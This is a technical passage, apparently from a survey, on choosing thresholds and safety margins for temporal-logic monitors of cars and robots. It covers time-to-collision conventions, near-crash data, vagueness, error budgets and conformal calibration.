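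With τ = 0.5 s, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 m/s², the two cars at 20 m/s need about 40 m between them, so a 12 m gap is far too small. For a rear car at 16 m/s and a front car at 10 m/s, the closing speed is 6 m/s and the safe distance is 38 m. Raising the response time τ to 1 s increases that distance to 51 m. RSS derives its threshold, but someone still has to choose the four parameters, and that choice can move the threshold by more than the 12 m gap.

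*Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment* (2026) explains that motion-based risk measures take little compute, need no training data and have a clear physical meaning, but rely on a fixed assumption about how road users will move. Its method instead learns risk from comparisons between moments. This avoids having to judge how dangerous each moment is in absolute terms, though an STL predicate built on the resulting ranking would still need a cut-off.

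### Thresholds in use

Road-safety researchers often use a threshold of 1.5 s. According to McClafferty and Walker, Hydén defined a serious conflict in 1987 as one in which at most 1.5 s remained when a road user began evasive action. Brown (1994) combined TTC with an observer's judgement of the risk, and a TTC of 1.5 s or less corresponded to the middle of the resulting scale.

The right threshold may depend on the situation. Jiao, Calvert and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified Probabilistic Approach to Traffic Conflict Detection*, point out that a time-to-collision (TTC) of 3 s can be dangerous on a motorway but harmless when two drivers cooperate in a lane change. A post-encroachment time of 2 s may be risky for cars at a junction but is common among cyclists. The consequences of a collision matter too. McClafferty and Walker cite the view that a pedestrian's conflict with a truck should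 count as more severe than one with a bicycle at the same TTC.

Aviation has more formal definitions. The US Federal Aviation Administration counts a near midair collision when two aircraft come within 500 feet (152 m) of each other, or when a pilot or crew member reports that a collision hazard existed. The second condition allows for judgement where the distance rule does not fit. TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on airliners, uses time. It divides the distance between two aircraft by their closing speed and tells the crew to climb or descend when the result falls below a limit, which ranges from 15 s at low altitude to 35 s at high altitude. It also uses a distance limit, because two aircraft that converge slowly can be very close while the computed time is still long.

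These figures are not interchangeable, because Hydén's 1.5 s applies at the start of an evasive manoeuvre, whereas a TTC threshold in a monitor applies at every moment. If a driver reacts early and brakes gently, TTC may never fall below 1.5 s, so a monitor using Hydén's number would warn only if the driver had failed to react.

### How well near-collisions predict crashes

A threshold would be easier to defend if crossing it reliably indicated a risk of crashing. The US road-safety agency NHTSA reported that near-crashes are roughly 10 to 15 times as frequent as crashes. They could therefore provide much more data, but the agency added that they needed to be validated as substitutes for crashes.

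The recorded frequency of near-crashes depends on how researchers search for them. In the SHRP 2 study, more than 3,100 Americans drove with cameras and sensors in their cars between 2010 and 2013. *Description of the SHRP 2 Naturalistic Database* reports that a dozen algorithms searched 5,512,900 trips for signs such as hard braking, and reviewers then confirmed 1,549 crashes and 2,705 near-crashes. McClafferty and Walker later reported nearly 7,000 near-crashes for the same study, more than twice as many, but about the same number of crashes (over 1,500).

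The evidence that near-crashes resemble crashes is stronger for severe near-crashes. McClafferty and Walker cite a 2010 analysis that found that crashes and near-crashes have similar causes and that their frequencies are strongly related. *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* supports using near-crashes of high and moderate severity in safety models. A looser threshold yields more events, but the extra events are weaker evidence about crashes.

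*Simulating the Unseen* (2025) is more critical of individual TTC values, finding no consensus on which threshold signifies danger unless the TTC is very low. It describes the relation to collision risk as ambiguous for values such as 1.0 to 2.5 s. Many events below 1.5 s end safely. It concludes that these measures are reliable for ranking events by severity but not for estimating absolute risk.

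One way to estimate absolute risk is to fit a statistical distribution to the most extreme near misses and extend it to the point of collision, such as a TTC of zero. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) reviews this approach, called extreme value theory, and describes how Anis and colleagues (2025) used TTC values from automated vehicles' perception data to estimate real-time crash risk on six road networks in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. Designers can compare the resulting probability with a risk they are willing to accept. But the estimate concerns events more extreme than most or all of the recorded ones, and *Simulating the Unseen* argues that it relies on strong, hard-to-check assumptions about the shape of the distribution.

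### Thresholds that depend on context

Jiao and colleagues let the threshold change with the situation. They define a conflict as an unusually close approach for its context, where the context includes speeds, accelerations, directions and vehicle lengths. A model learns the distribution of spacing between vehicles in each context. If F(s) is the share of interactions in that context with a spacing below s, the conflict probability is

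C = (1 − F(s))ⁿ.

C is the probability that n independent interactions from the same context would all have a larger spacing than the current one. The choice of n determines how extreme an approach must be to trigger a warning. Jiao and colleagues warn when C exceeds 0.5, and n = 17 worked best in their test. With these values, a warning requires F(s) to be below 1 − 0.5^(1/17), or about 4%, so "near" means closer than about 96% of vehicles come in comparable circumstances.

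The model was trained on lane changes on German motorways and tested on 66 near-crashes from an American study in the early 2000s. The threshold for each measure was the one that best separated the three seconds before the closest approach from the first three seconds of the recording.

| Measure | Best threshold | Near-crashes detected | Recordings with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTC | 4.2 s | 93.9% | 0% |
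| Context-dependent probability | n = 17 | 95.5% | 4.5% |
| Required deceleration | 0.45 m/s² | 92.4% | 7.6% |

The context-dependent measure detected one more near-crash than TTC and gave three more false alarms, so it had no clear advantage on this test. The test favoured TTC because 64 of the 66 near-crashes involved a vehicle directly ahead or behind. However, the context-dependent measure detected two events that both other measures missed.

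The TTC threshold of 4.2 s is nearly three times Hydén's. It produced no false alarms, but this is weak evidence about ordinary driving, because Jiao and colleagues chose and tested the thresholds on the same events and excluded any recording with hard braking in the first three seconds. Many drivers approaching a red light or a queue have a TTC below 4.2 s without being in any danger.

Defining "near" by what is usual in a given context assumes that people there generally keep an acceptable distance. If most drivers on a road follow too closely, a dangerous gap is normal there and produces no warning.

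### One measurement and several verdicts

Suppose a car's perception system measures a gap of 12 m that is closing at 6 m/s. The time to collision (TTC) is 2.0 s, which is 0.5 s above a near-collision threshold of 1.5 s. If the gap may be wrong by 2 m and the closing speed by 1 m/s, the smallest possible TTC is 10/7 = 1.43 s and the largest is 14/5 = 2.8 s. This range includes 1.5 s, so the verdict is undecided.

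Division makes the error in TTC uneven. For a gap of 60 m closing at 2 m/s, the same measurement errors allow any TTC from 19 s to 62 s. No single ε in seconds suits both cases. Multiplying the condition g / v ≥ 1.5 by v gives the equivalent predicate

h = g − 1.5v,

which is in metres and has an error of at most 2 + 1.5 · 1 = 3.5 m at every speed. For the first measurement, h = 12 − 9 = 3 m, so the true value lies between −0.5 m and 6.5 m. The verdict is again undecided, and a slightly more accurate sensor would settle it. The second measurement gives 57 m, which is far more than the error. The new predicate also behaves sensibly when the gap is opening, because v is then negative and h is large.

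The choice of threshold has a larger effect than the sensor here. The whole range from 1.43 s to 2.8 s is above a threshold of 1.0 s, which means the car is certainly not near a collision, but below Jiao and colleagues' threshold of 4.2 s, which means it certainly is. A perfect sensor would report exactly 2.0 s, and the two thresholds would still give opposite results.

### Four ways to choose the threshold

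| Method | What it needs | What the threshold represents | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert rule | an agreed convention | what a profession calls serious | one number for many situations |
| Best fit to labels | examples labelled near and not near | the cut-off that best reproduces the labels | depends on how the fit counts errors |
| High-recall calibration | examples labelled near | a limit on the share of near cases missed | no limit on false alarms |
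| Mining from demonstrations | recordings of successful behaviour | the range of values in those recordings | no evidence of where failure begins |

The best-fit threshold depends on the ratio of safe to dangerous examples. Jiao and colleagues used equal numbers of safe and dangerous stretches of driving, but near-crashes are rare on real roads. In the SHRP 2 recordings, a detector that raised a false alarm on 1% of trips would produce about 55,000 false alarms, or 20 for each of the 2,705 near-crashes. A threshold fitted to those trips would probably be much stricter.

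High-recall calibration treats missing a near case as a worse error than a false alarm. Agrawal and colleagues used it to set how similar a situation must be to a forbidden image before their safety filter treats it as a failure. In their car simulation, three sets of labels counted two positions as similar if they were within 0.3, 0.4 or 0.5 m of each other. Only the filter's threshold changed between the three. On average, the car's closest approach to the forbidden position was 0.38, 0.48 and 0.57 m respectively. Because the calibration reproduced each labeller's idea of "near" well, it could not be used to determine which of the three was right.

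Mining thresholds from data avoids the need for labels. *Video2STL* (Atasever, Azbijari and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model to write STL formulas without numbers from a video of a task. It then sets the thresholds for predicates such as "near" and "upright" from the robot's successful runs. For an upper limit, such as the distance that still counts as near, it takes a high quantile of the measured values, for example the 95th percentile, because using the largest value would let one unusual moment determine the threshold. It sets time limits in the same way, using 70% of the runs to set both thresholds and time limits, and then discards any formula that too many of the remaining runs violate.

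Robots trained with these formulas completed four simulated manipulation tasks in 85.8% of episodes on average, compared with 81.5% for the benchmark's hand-written rewards. The exception was standing a peg on its end with a robot arm. The mined tolerance for "upright" was 15.9°, but a free-standing peg tips over at 11.8°, and the robot often let go while the peg was leaning too far. It got the peg upright at some point in 59% of episodes, but the peg was still standing at the end in only 5%. A gripper can hold a peg at angles where it would fall if released, so successful runs may well include such angles, and the limit could not be learned from those runs alone.

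A near-collision threshold mined from safe driving would describe careful drivers' habits, because they rarely approach the limit of safety. If designers set it at the 5th percentile of the recorded clearances, one in twenty moments of that safe driving would count as near-collisions, and an "always" formula would reject every run that contains one.

### Embedding Temporal Logic

Some notions have no convenient measure such as TTC. Embedding Temporal Logic (ETL), the language used in Kapoor and colleagues' gripper monitor, lets an engineer define them with reference images. An ETL predicate contains the encodings of these images, a distance function, a threshold and a rule for combining the distances to several images. If the rule takes the minimum, the predicate is true when the current image is close enough to at least one reference image. The predicate's robustness degree is the threshold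 minus the combined distance. ETL uses the same temporal operators as LTL.

Embedding distances have no physical unit, so an expert could not propose a threshold such as 0.409 unaided. Kapoor and colleagues set the threshold from labelled recordings in two ways. The first tries every observed distance as a cut-off and keeps the one with the highest F1 score, which balances missed cases against false detections. The second uses conformal calibration on whole recordings so that, with at least 90% probability, the monitor detects every moment in a new recording when the predicate is true.

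They first tested ETL on 100 trajectories of a simulated car whose true position was known. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, recall is the share of true cases that the monitor detects, and agreement is the share of all frames on which the monitor and the true state match.

| Predicate | Threshold | Precision | Recall | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the goal | best F1 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 98.6% |
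| At the goal | conformal | 0.79 | 0.93 | 98.5% |
| Near the obstacle | best F1 | 0.69 | 0.94 | 96.5% |
| Near the obstacle | conformal | 0.70 | 0.92 | 96.5% |

For the goal predicate, the conformal threshold raised recall from 0.83 to 0.93 and lowered precision from 0.87 to 0.79. Kapoor and colleagues present this trade as safety-oriented, but whether it is depends on the formula. In "eventually reach the goal", the dangerous error is reporting an arrival that has not happened, and the share of reported arrivals that were false rose from 13% to 21%. High recall is the safe choice for "near the obstacle", because a missed case means undetected danger. For that predicate, however, the conformal threshold slightly lowered recall. The best-F1 threshold was already loose, and conformal calibration is designed to reach a chosen level of recall, not the highest possible.

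The high agreement also partly reflects how rarely the car was near the obstacle. The precision and recall figures imply that it was near in only about 7% of frames, so a monitor that never reported the obstacle would have agreed with the true state about 93% of the time. The monitor did much better on the requirement to reach one goal and then another, giving the correct result in every episode.

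In three simulated manipulation tasks, Kapoor and colleagues compared the F1 scores of ETL with those of two methods that detect unusual embeddings without a formula.

| Task | ETL, best-F1 threshold | ETL, conformal threshold | logpZO | PCA-kmeans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 0.897 | 0.887 | 0.844 | 0.852 |
| Sorting blocks | 0.593 | 0.556 | 0.534 | 0.585 |
| Picking and placing | 0.961 | 0.923 | 0.992 | 0.815 |
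| Average | 0.817 | 0.789 | 0.790 | 0.751 |

ETL's advantage over logpZO, the better of the two, is small on average and disappears with the conformal threshold. All the methods did poorly at sorting.

The last test used DROID, a collection of recordings of real robot arms. On five tasks with several phases, ETL had an average F1 score of 0.813 and identified the correct order of phases in four. It got the order wrong in one recording, whose phases produced similar embeddings. Qwen2-VL-2B, a small vision-language model from 2024, judged the same frames, scored 0.390 and got the order right in two tasks. Current models might narrow that gap.

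A threshold can fail badly when two situations look alike. In another DROID experiment, the robot had to grasp an object and later release it. An open gripper looks much the same before the grasp as after the release, and the "released" predicate had a recall of 1.00 but a precision of 0.16. Its agreement with the true state was also 0.16, so it was true on almost every frame. The monitor still reported the correct order in every episode. A predicate that is nearly always true will satisfy "grasped, then released" as soon as the monitor detects a grasp, so a correct verdict on the whole formula is weak evidence that its predicates detect the states they are named after.

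### Can a safety margin absorb vagueness?

A safety margin allows for measurement error, which better instruments can reveal. A borderline near-collision seems different, because two raters who know that the time to collision was exactly 2.0 s may still disagree about whether to call it one, and no instrument would show that one of them was wrong.

In 1975, Kit Fine applied supervaluationism, one of three main philosophical accounts of such cases, to vague language. On this account, a statement is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making its vague words precise, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. This gives a rule with two thresholds. Suppose designers accept any time-to-collision threshold from 1.0 s to 2.5 s, the range that *Simulating the Unseen* calls ambiguous. An event below 1.0 s is then clearly a near-collision, an event at or above 2.5 s clearly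 is not, and anything in between is borderline.

For the formula "always TTC ≥ threshold", it is enough to evaluate the lower and higher thresholds. If the lowest TTC on a trajectory is 2.0 s, the robustness degree is 1.0 with the lower threshold and −0.5 with the higher one, so the trajectory is borderline. Interval STL gives the same result if the threshold is an interval. Supervaluationism and interval STL differ on formulas that use a vague predicate more than once. "Near or not near" is true for every choice of threshold, so a supervaluationist counts it as true even in a borderline case. Interval STL returns "undecided" because it does not require both occurrences of "near" to use the same threshold.

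On the epistemic view, which Timothy Williamson defended in 1994, "near" has a sharp boundary, but nobody can know where it is. If so, a large enough safety margin would cover a misplaced threshold. Choosing that margin requires a bound on the error, however, and nobody can obtain one by comparing the threshold with the true boundary, since labels record only what people believe about it. Williamson also argues that knowledge requires a margin for error, so one can know that an event was not near only if very similar events were not near either. In practice, this means staying well away from the borderline region, as the two-threshold rule does.

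The third account allows degrees of truth. Joseph Goguen proposed a logic of this kind for vague words in 1969, building on Lotfi Zadeh's fuzzy sets. "Near" could have degree 1 up to a TTC of 1.0 s and fall linearly to 0 at 2.5 s, which gives 0.33 at 2.0 s. Fuzzy logic commonly combines degrees with the minimum and maximum, as STL does, but a degree of truth describes how well a word fits an event, while a robustness degree describes how large an error would have to be to change a verdict. With the measurement errors above, the TTC may be anywhere from 1.43 s to 2.8 s, so the degree of nearness may be anywhere from 0.71 to 0. A planner that must accept or reject a plan also still needs a cut-off on the degree.

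When deciding whether to accept a plan, designers can handle vagueness the same way under all three accounts. They take the strictest acceptable threshold and add a margin for measurement error. Here the lowest possible TTC must be at least 2.5 s, so 1.43 s is not enough. An engineer searching recordings for definite near-collisions would do the opposite and report an event only if its highest possible TTC was below 1.0 s.

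Designers still have to keep the allowance for measurement error separate from the one for vagueness, because a better sensor justifies reducing only the first. Calibration alone also cannot set a combined margin. It compares predictions with true values, and if labellers have to answer yes or no on borderline events, their guesses are recorded as true values. Designers could instead let labellers mark events as borderline and calibrate each of the two thresholds on the clear cases.

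The limits in the two-threshold rule are as arbitrary as the single threshold they replace, as critics often point out. The sorites puzzle returns at 2.5 s because 2.49 s is hardly different, a problem philosophers call higher-order vagueness. Moving the upper limit also changes which plans the planner accepts, just as moving a single threshold would. The rule does, however, separate events that are undecided because of measurement error, which need a better sensor or longer observation, from borderline events, which need a decision by whoever is responsible for the requirement.

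## Choosing the size of the margin

An error bound can come from analyzing everything that could cause error, or from the recorded errors of earlier predictions. The analysis usually starts with an error budget, which lists the sources of error and the most that each can contribute.

### An error budget for the clearance

The robot's predicted trajectory comes closest to the pedestrian at step 3, where the clearance of 1.3 m is 0.3 m above the threshold. Suppose the steps are one second apart and the world model also predicts four states between each pair of steps, so its predictions are 0.2 s apart. None of these extra states has a clearance below 1.3 m.

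| Source of error | Most it can take off the clearance |
|---|---|
| Reading the clearance from the latent state | 0.10 m |
| Predicting the latent state | 0.08 m |
| Movement between two predictions | 0.10 m |
| Total | 0.28 m |

The total is 0.02 m below the 0.30 m margin, so the robot keeps its distance. The goal part of the formula has a margin of only 0.15 m, but it concerns a different distance with different errors, so it needs its own error budget.

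The first two entries add up because the grounding error on an imagined trajectory splits into two parts. Let ẑ be the latent state that the world model predicts for some future moment, and z the latent state that the encoder computes once the image from that moment arrives. Then

ĥ(ẑ) − h(x) = [ĥ(ẑ) − ĥ(z)] + [ĥ(z) − h(x)].

The first bracket is the effect of predicting the wrong latent state, and the second is the learned predicate's error on the correct state. Both are in metres. An engineer who has measured only the distance between ẑ and z can multiply it by the predicate's Lipschitz constant to get an upper bound on the size of the first bracket.

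### Movement between samples

The pedestrian moves between predictions. No moment is more than 0.1 s from the nearest prediction, so if the clearance changes at no more than 1 m/s, it can fall by at most 0.1 m in that time. This gives the 0.10 m in the table.

The full 0.10 m is necessary only if two neighbouring clearances are equal. In general, for neighbouring clearances c₁ and c₂, a speed limit v and a time step Δ, the clearance between them cannot fall below

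(c₁ + c₂ − vΔ) / 2.

If both sides are 1.3 m, the lowest possible value is 1.2 m. If one side is 1.3 m and the other is 1.4 m, the lowest possible value is 1.25 m, so the budget would need only 0.05 m for movement.

The speed limit has to cover both the robot and the pedestrian. If the robot drives at 0.7 m/s towards someone walking at 1.4 m/s, the clearance shrinks at 2.1 m/s. The sampling term then rises to 0.21 m and the total to 0.39 m, which is too much. Halving the time step to 0.1 s would reduce the total to 0.285 m without improving the camera or the world model.

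An "eventually" applied directly to a predicate needs no sampling term. If the robot is inside the goal region at one of the sampled moments, it has reached the goal, whatever happens between samples.

Fainekos and Pappas (2007), in *Robust Sampling for MITL Specifications*, prove a general result for a logic closely related to STL. Let E be the most that a signal can change during one time step. If the robustness degree of the sampled signal exceeds E, the continuous signal satisfies the formula too. For the theorem to apply, the engineer must first lengthen each "always" window by one step at each end and shorten each "eventually" window by the same amount. The time step must also be small compared with the windows, and less than a third of the shortest window is enough. If the step is too large, a window might contain no samples, and an "always" over it would be vacuously true.

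In the running example, E is 0.20 m, twice the sampling term in the budget. Using E in place of that term would raise the total to 0.38 m, and the plan would fail. The theorem uses a full step because its proof works through nested formulas and shows at each level that the subformula holds throughout one step before and after the sample. The half-step argument is enough for the robot because the "always" in its specification applies directly to a predicate and there are samples at both ends of the window.

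Two of Fainekos and Pappas's examples show how one margin can cover both sampling and measurement noise. The signal sin t + sin 2t never changes faster than 3 units per unit of time, so it can change by at most 0.6 between samples taken 0.2 apart, which makes E 0.6. The sampled signal met its requirement with a robustness degree of 0.743, so the continuous signal met it too. In the second example, the samples were 0.5 apart and each could be wrong by 0.1. Two readings could therefore differ by 1.5 from movement and 0.2 from noise, or 1.7 in total. The requirement was easier, and the robustness degree of 1.737 was just enough. If the robustness degree is too small, the test is inconclusive, and the engineer has to sample more often or find a tighter limit on how fast the signal changes.

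### When adding the terms is too cautious

The sum of 0.28 m assumes all three errors reach their maximum at the same moment and in the same direction. For the sampling term to reach its maximum, the pedestrian must approach at full speed for 0.1 s and then immediately retreat at full speed.

If the reading and prediction errors are independent and average zero, they often partly cancel. The standard deviation of their sum is the square root of the sum of their squared standard deviations. If 0.10 m and 0.08 m are each two standard deviations, two standard deviations of the combined error are √(0.10² + 0.08²), or about 0.13 m, instead of the 0.18 m that adding them would give. This calculation is wrong if the two figures are hard limits or if the errors have a common cause. Fog, for instance, could make the encoder misplace the pedestrian now and the world model mispredict the next few seconds.

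A budget can also count the same error twice. For example, the errors that Waldner and colleagues measured already include both prediction and reading errors, so adding a separate prediction term would make the margin too large.

When the terms hold only with a stated probability, their failure probabilities also add up. If the reading bound and the prediction bound each fail in at most 5% of runs, their sum may fail in up to 10%.

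### Worst-case bounds

Tests alone cannot show that the reading error never exceeds 0.10 m, because the next image may differ from every tested image. A worst-case bound also requires assuming that the robot stays in a known operating region that the tests cover, and that the error is smooth, meaning it cannot change abruptly between similar situations.

Suppose the learned predicate was wrong by at most 0.04 m in every test. Every position in the operating region is within 0.2 m of a tested one, and the error changes by at most 0.3 m per metre of movement. The error anywhere in the region is then at most

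0.04 + 0.3 · 0.2 = 0.10 m.

Here "position" has to include everything that affects the image. If lighting and clothing also matter, the tests must cover combinations of position, lighting and clothing, and the number of combinations grows very quickly.

*Safe Output Feedback Motion Planning from Images via Learned Perception Modules* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2022) uses bounds of this kind to plan motions for simulated robots with cameras. A network estimates part of the robot's state, such as a car's position and heading, from an image, and the planner keeps the robot inside a trusted domain around the training data. The paper compares three bounds on the network's error.

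The simplest margin is one number for the whole trusted domain. A single region of poor performance can make it very loose. The second takes the error at the planned state and adds an allowance for how far the robot may stray from it. This margin is tighter close to the plan, but it grows in proportion to the possible deviation, even where the true error stays constant. The third takes the largest training error near the planned path and adds a fixed allowance for the gaps between training examples, as in the calculation above. It can be the tightest of the three when the robot may stray far from its plan.

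With 250,000 training images of a car among obstacles, Chou and colleagues' planner kept to the trusted domain and reduced the car's deviation from its planned path to an average of 17.5% of its initial size by the end of a run. When they let the planner leave the trusted domain, the deviation grew to an average of 17 times its initial size, although the spread was so wide that a few runs with very large deviations probably account for much of this figure.

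These worst-case bounds give only a probabilistic guarantee of safety. They depend on the Lipschitz constant of the error, whose exact value is unknown, so Chou and colleagues estimate it from sampled data with extreme value theory. The estimate is at least as large as the true constant with a chosen probability, but that probability is guaranteed only in the limit of infinitely many samples.

### Conformal calibration

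Conformal calibration allows the error bound to fail at a stated rate, but requires no assumptions about smoothness or how the model works. An engineer collects the model's errors on held-out data and uses their ranking to set the bound.

Suppose the engineer has 99 held-out errors and will accept a failure rate of 10%. The bound is the 90th smallest error. The general rule, which Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024) explain in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, is to sort K errors and take number

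p = ⌈(K + 1)(1 − δ)⌉,

where δ is the failure rate and the brackets mean rounding up. For K = 99 and δ = 0.1, p is 100 · 0.9 = 90.

The rule works because, if the next error comes from the same source as the 99 held-out errors, it is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among all 100. It exceeds the 90th smallest held-out error only if its rank is between 91 and 100, which has a probability of 10%. The argument does not depend on the shape of the error distribution, so it applies to both good and bad models, although a bad model gets a larger bound.

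The bound is also not needlessly large. If ties between errors have probability zero, its coverage (the probability that it holds) is at most 1 − δ + 1/(K + 1), or 91% in this example.

A stricter failure rate requires more data. For 1%, the rule takes the 99th smallest of 99 errors, which is the largest. For 0.1%, it would take the 100th smallest of 99, which does not exist, so the bound is infinite. The engineer would need at least 999 errors to get a finite bound.

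The argument about ranks requires the errors to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change their joint probability distribution. Errors from independent recordings from the same robot in the same building would be exchangeable, but a move to another building could break the assumption. Errors from ninety-nine consecutive video frames are not exchangeable with those from a new recording, because neighbouring frames have nearly the same error and the new recording may be quite different. The usual solution is to take one number from each recording, such as its largest error.

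The 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets. An unlucky set of 99 errors gives a bound that is too small, and every later run uses that bound. For continuous errors, the standard deviation of coverage between calibration sets is about 3 percentage points with 99 errors and about 1 point with 999.

A conformal bound limits how often failures occur, but not where. The worst-case bound of 0.10 m above holds at every position in the region, including a dark corner that the robot rarely visits. A conformal bound with 90% coverage could fail every time the robot enters that corner, as long as the robot does so in no more than one run in ten.

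### Calibrating the formula or its inputs

An engineer can calibrate either the errors in a formula's inputs or the error in its value. The 2022 study of runtime verification by Lindemann and colleagues compares the two approaches. Their monitor observes the first part of a trajectory, a neural network predicts the rest, and the monitor must decide whether the whole trajectory will satisfy an STL formula.

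The direct method calibrates the formula's value. For each held-out trajectory, it computes the robustness degree twice, once with the predictions and once with what happened, and records the difference ρ̂ − ρ. A positive difference means the prediction was too optimistic. The p-th smallest difference is the safety margin C, and the monitor accepts a new trajectory only if ρ̂ > C. For the robot, this would take 99 recorded runs in which it carried out its plan. If the 90th smallest difference was 0.12 m, the monitor would accept the plan with ρ̂ = 0.15 m.

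This single number can replace the whole error budget. It includes the reading and prediction errors, and the movement between samples if the engineer records the true positions often enough to catch the closest approach. Errors that do not affect ρ̂ do not enlarge the margin. An example is an overestimated clearance at step 0, when the pedestrian is far away.

The indirect method calibrates the predicted states by bounding the distance between the predicted and actual state at each future time step. It then converts these bounds into lower bounds on the predicates' values and carries those through the formula, as interval STL does. All the distance bounds must hold at once, so each may fail with probability at most δ/H, where H is the number of predicted steps.

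Because of that division, the method needs a lot of data. The robot has 25 predictions after the current moment, so a total failure rate of 10% leaves 0.4% for each. A finite bound then requires at least 249 calibration runs, compared with nine for the direct method.

Lindemann and colleagues tested both methods on a simulated F-16 aircraft that had to stay above 750 m for the next 200 time steps, or two seconds. They used 5,680 calibration trajectories and a failure rate of 5%. For the direct method, the rule selects the 5,397th smallest difference. For the indirect method, each step's failure rate is 0.025%, and the rule selects the 5,680th smallest error, which is the largest in the calibration set, so the method's estimates of the robustness degree were more cautious. Neither method wrongly accepted any of the 100 test trajectories, and the direct method's bound held in 96 of them.

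The second test used a simulated car that had to follow a long left turn. The car was tested with two steering controllers and two requirements, one that limited its distance from the lane centre and one that required it to return to the centre soon after drifting away. The simulator was slow, so each controller had only 200 calibration trajectories, too few for the indirect method. The direct method's bound held in 95, 95, 98 and 92 of 100 test runs for the four combinations of controller and requirement. The 92 is below the target of 95, but random variation can easily explain the difference. The monitor accepted at most two violating runs in any combination.

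The indirect method still helps an engineer see why a plan failed, because it gives a separate worst case for each predicate at each time. A robot could use these worst cases to change only the part of its plan that is in doubt. The indirect method's bounds also apply to any formula over the same predicted steps, whereas the direct method's margin applies to only one formula. Neither method requires retraining the network when the formula changes.

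### Two ways to monitor from images

The two camera-based monitors that Hoxha and colleagues compared differ in the same way, although their formulas concern the past and require no prediction. The formulas use seven predicates, including clearances in several directions, and each monitor's network takes only the last four 64-by-64-pixel images as input.

The rolling monitor stores its estimates of the seven current values and subtracts an error bound from each. Calibration therefore comes before temporal composition, in which "always" and "eventually" combine values from different times.

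The semantic-basis monitor calibrates after temporal composition, because its network estimates the results of the temporal operators directly. The network has 70 outputs, one for each combination of two operators ("always" and "eventually"), seven predicates and five windows. The longest window reaches back 16 steps.

Both monitors can evaluate many formulas without retraining. The rolling monitor handles any negation-free formula over the seven predicates that looks back at most 16 steps, including nested ones. The semantic-basis monitor handles only combinations of its 70 outputs with "and" and "or". Hoxha and colleagues prove that no representation sufficient for every formula in this smaller family can contain less information than these 70 values. Each of the 70 is the value of a formula in the family, so any sufficient representation must determine all of them.

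The difference in calibration becomes important over long windows. When the window reaches 16 steps back, the rolling monitor's estimate depends on 17 stored values, and one large overestimate among them could hide the moment of closest approach. Its bound therefore has to cover the largest of 17 errors. The semantic-basis monitor's bound has to cover only one error, but its network has a harder task because it must estimate the minimum over the whole window from only the last four images.

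For each calibration episode, Hoxha and colleagues divide the overestimate in each value by a scale for that value, take the largest result, and rank these results across episodes. The scales prevent one imprecise predicate from enlarging the bounds on all the others. Including every output of the network gives one bound that covers all the formulas in the family. The figures below include only the values that the formula uses, which makes the bound smaller but limits the guarantee to that formula. An engineer who changes the formula can reuse the stored errors and only has to rank them again.

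The first test simulated a robot driving to its goal among three pedestrians at a crossroad, with fog, compression artefacts and noise in the images. It used 5,000 training, 1,000 calibration and 500 test episodes. The second used recordings of real traffic from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, with 50,000 scenes for training, 1,066 for calibration and 567 for testing. Each scene lasts 8.8 s and has 88 steps. The movements were real, but the researchers drew the images as overhead views from the recorded positions, so the test shows little about how well the monitors would work with a real camera.

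This table covers the requirement that the front clearance was always sufficient over the last 1, 4 or 16 steps. "Radius" is the amount the monitor subtracts, and "certified" is the share of all steps where the result was still positive. The failure rate is 10%.

| Test and window | Rolling: radius | Rolling: certified | Semantic basis: radius | Semantic basis: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossroad, 1 step | 0.21 | 98.6% | 0.33 | 98.9% |
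| Crossroad, 4 steps | 0.38 | 95.8% | 0.39 | 96.7% |
| Crossroad, 16 steps | 2.25 | 60.0% | 0.56 | 87.4% |
| Waymo, 1 step | 0.91 | 98.1% | 0.81 | 98.1% |
| Waymo, 4 steps | 1.64 | 91.0% | 0.82 | 96.9% |
| Waymo, 16 steps | 2.94 | 74.4% | 1.91 | 85.5% |

The front clearance was sufficient at practically every step in both tests, so nearly all the steps that the monitors did not certify were safe. On the crossroad with a 16-step window, 40% of steps were safe but uncertified with the rolling monitor, compared with 13% with the semantic-basis monitor. A smaller radius can still yield fewer certificates. With a one-step window on the crossroad, the rolling monitor subtracts less than the semantic-basis monitor but certifies slightly fewer steps, because the two monitors subtract from different estimates.

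Hoxha and colleagues added a baseline that calibrates each stored value separately with a two-sided bound. Much like the indirect method, it divides the 10% failure rate among all the values in the formula. The baseline's radius for 16 steps on the crossroad was 6.68, and it certified only 36.2% of steps. The rolling monitor uses the same kind of estimates, so most of its advantage probably comes from ranking the largest error in each window instead of dividing the failure rate.

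Other formulas gave similar results. One Waymo rule for lane changes requires three clearances (p_f, p_l and p_r) to have been sufficient over the last four steps. The semantic-basis monitor certified 76.8% of steps and the rolling monitor 68.4%, with no false certificates. For the front clearance alone, requiring it to be sufficient at only one of the last four steps instead of all four raised the semantic-basis monitor's share from 96.9% to 99.2% and the rolling monitor's from 91.0% to 97.2%. The rolling monitor's radius stayed at 1.64 because "eventually" combines the same stored values as "always" in a different way.

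The monitors certified few steps under harder requirements. Three further predicates, p_s, p_τ and p_h, all held over the last four steps at 34% of the Waymo steps. The semantic-basis monitor certified this combination at 2.6% of steps, and the rolling monitor at 0.2%.

### Random times and whole episodes

All of these figures come from a random-time guarantee. Hoxha and colleagues picked one random moment from each calibration episode and ranked the errors at those moments. The bound holds with at least 90% probability at one randomly chosen moment of a new episode. It can therefore fail for a tenth of every episode, which is a serious gap if the robot depends on the monitor throughout.

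A whole-episode guarantee uses the largest error in each calibration episode instead. With at least 90% probability, the bound then holds at every moment of a new episode. The requirements in this table are the same as before.

| Test and window | Rolling: radius | Rolling: certified | Semantic basis: radius | Semantic basis: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossroad, 1 step | 6.67 | 53.0% | 5.78 | 54.2% |
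| Crossroad, 4 steps | 6.67 | 49.1% | 5.82 | 49.8% |
| Crossroad, 16 steps | 6.67 | 36.2% | 5.61 | 36.5% |
| Waymo, 1 step | 4.27 | 78.8% | 5.96 | 70.7% |
| Waymo, 4 steps | 4.27 | 75.4% | 6.36 | 64.1% |
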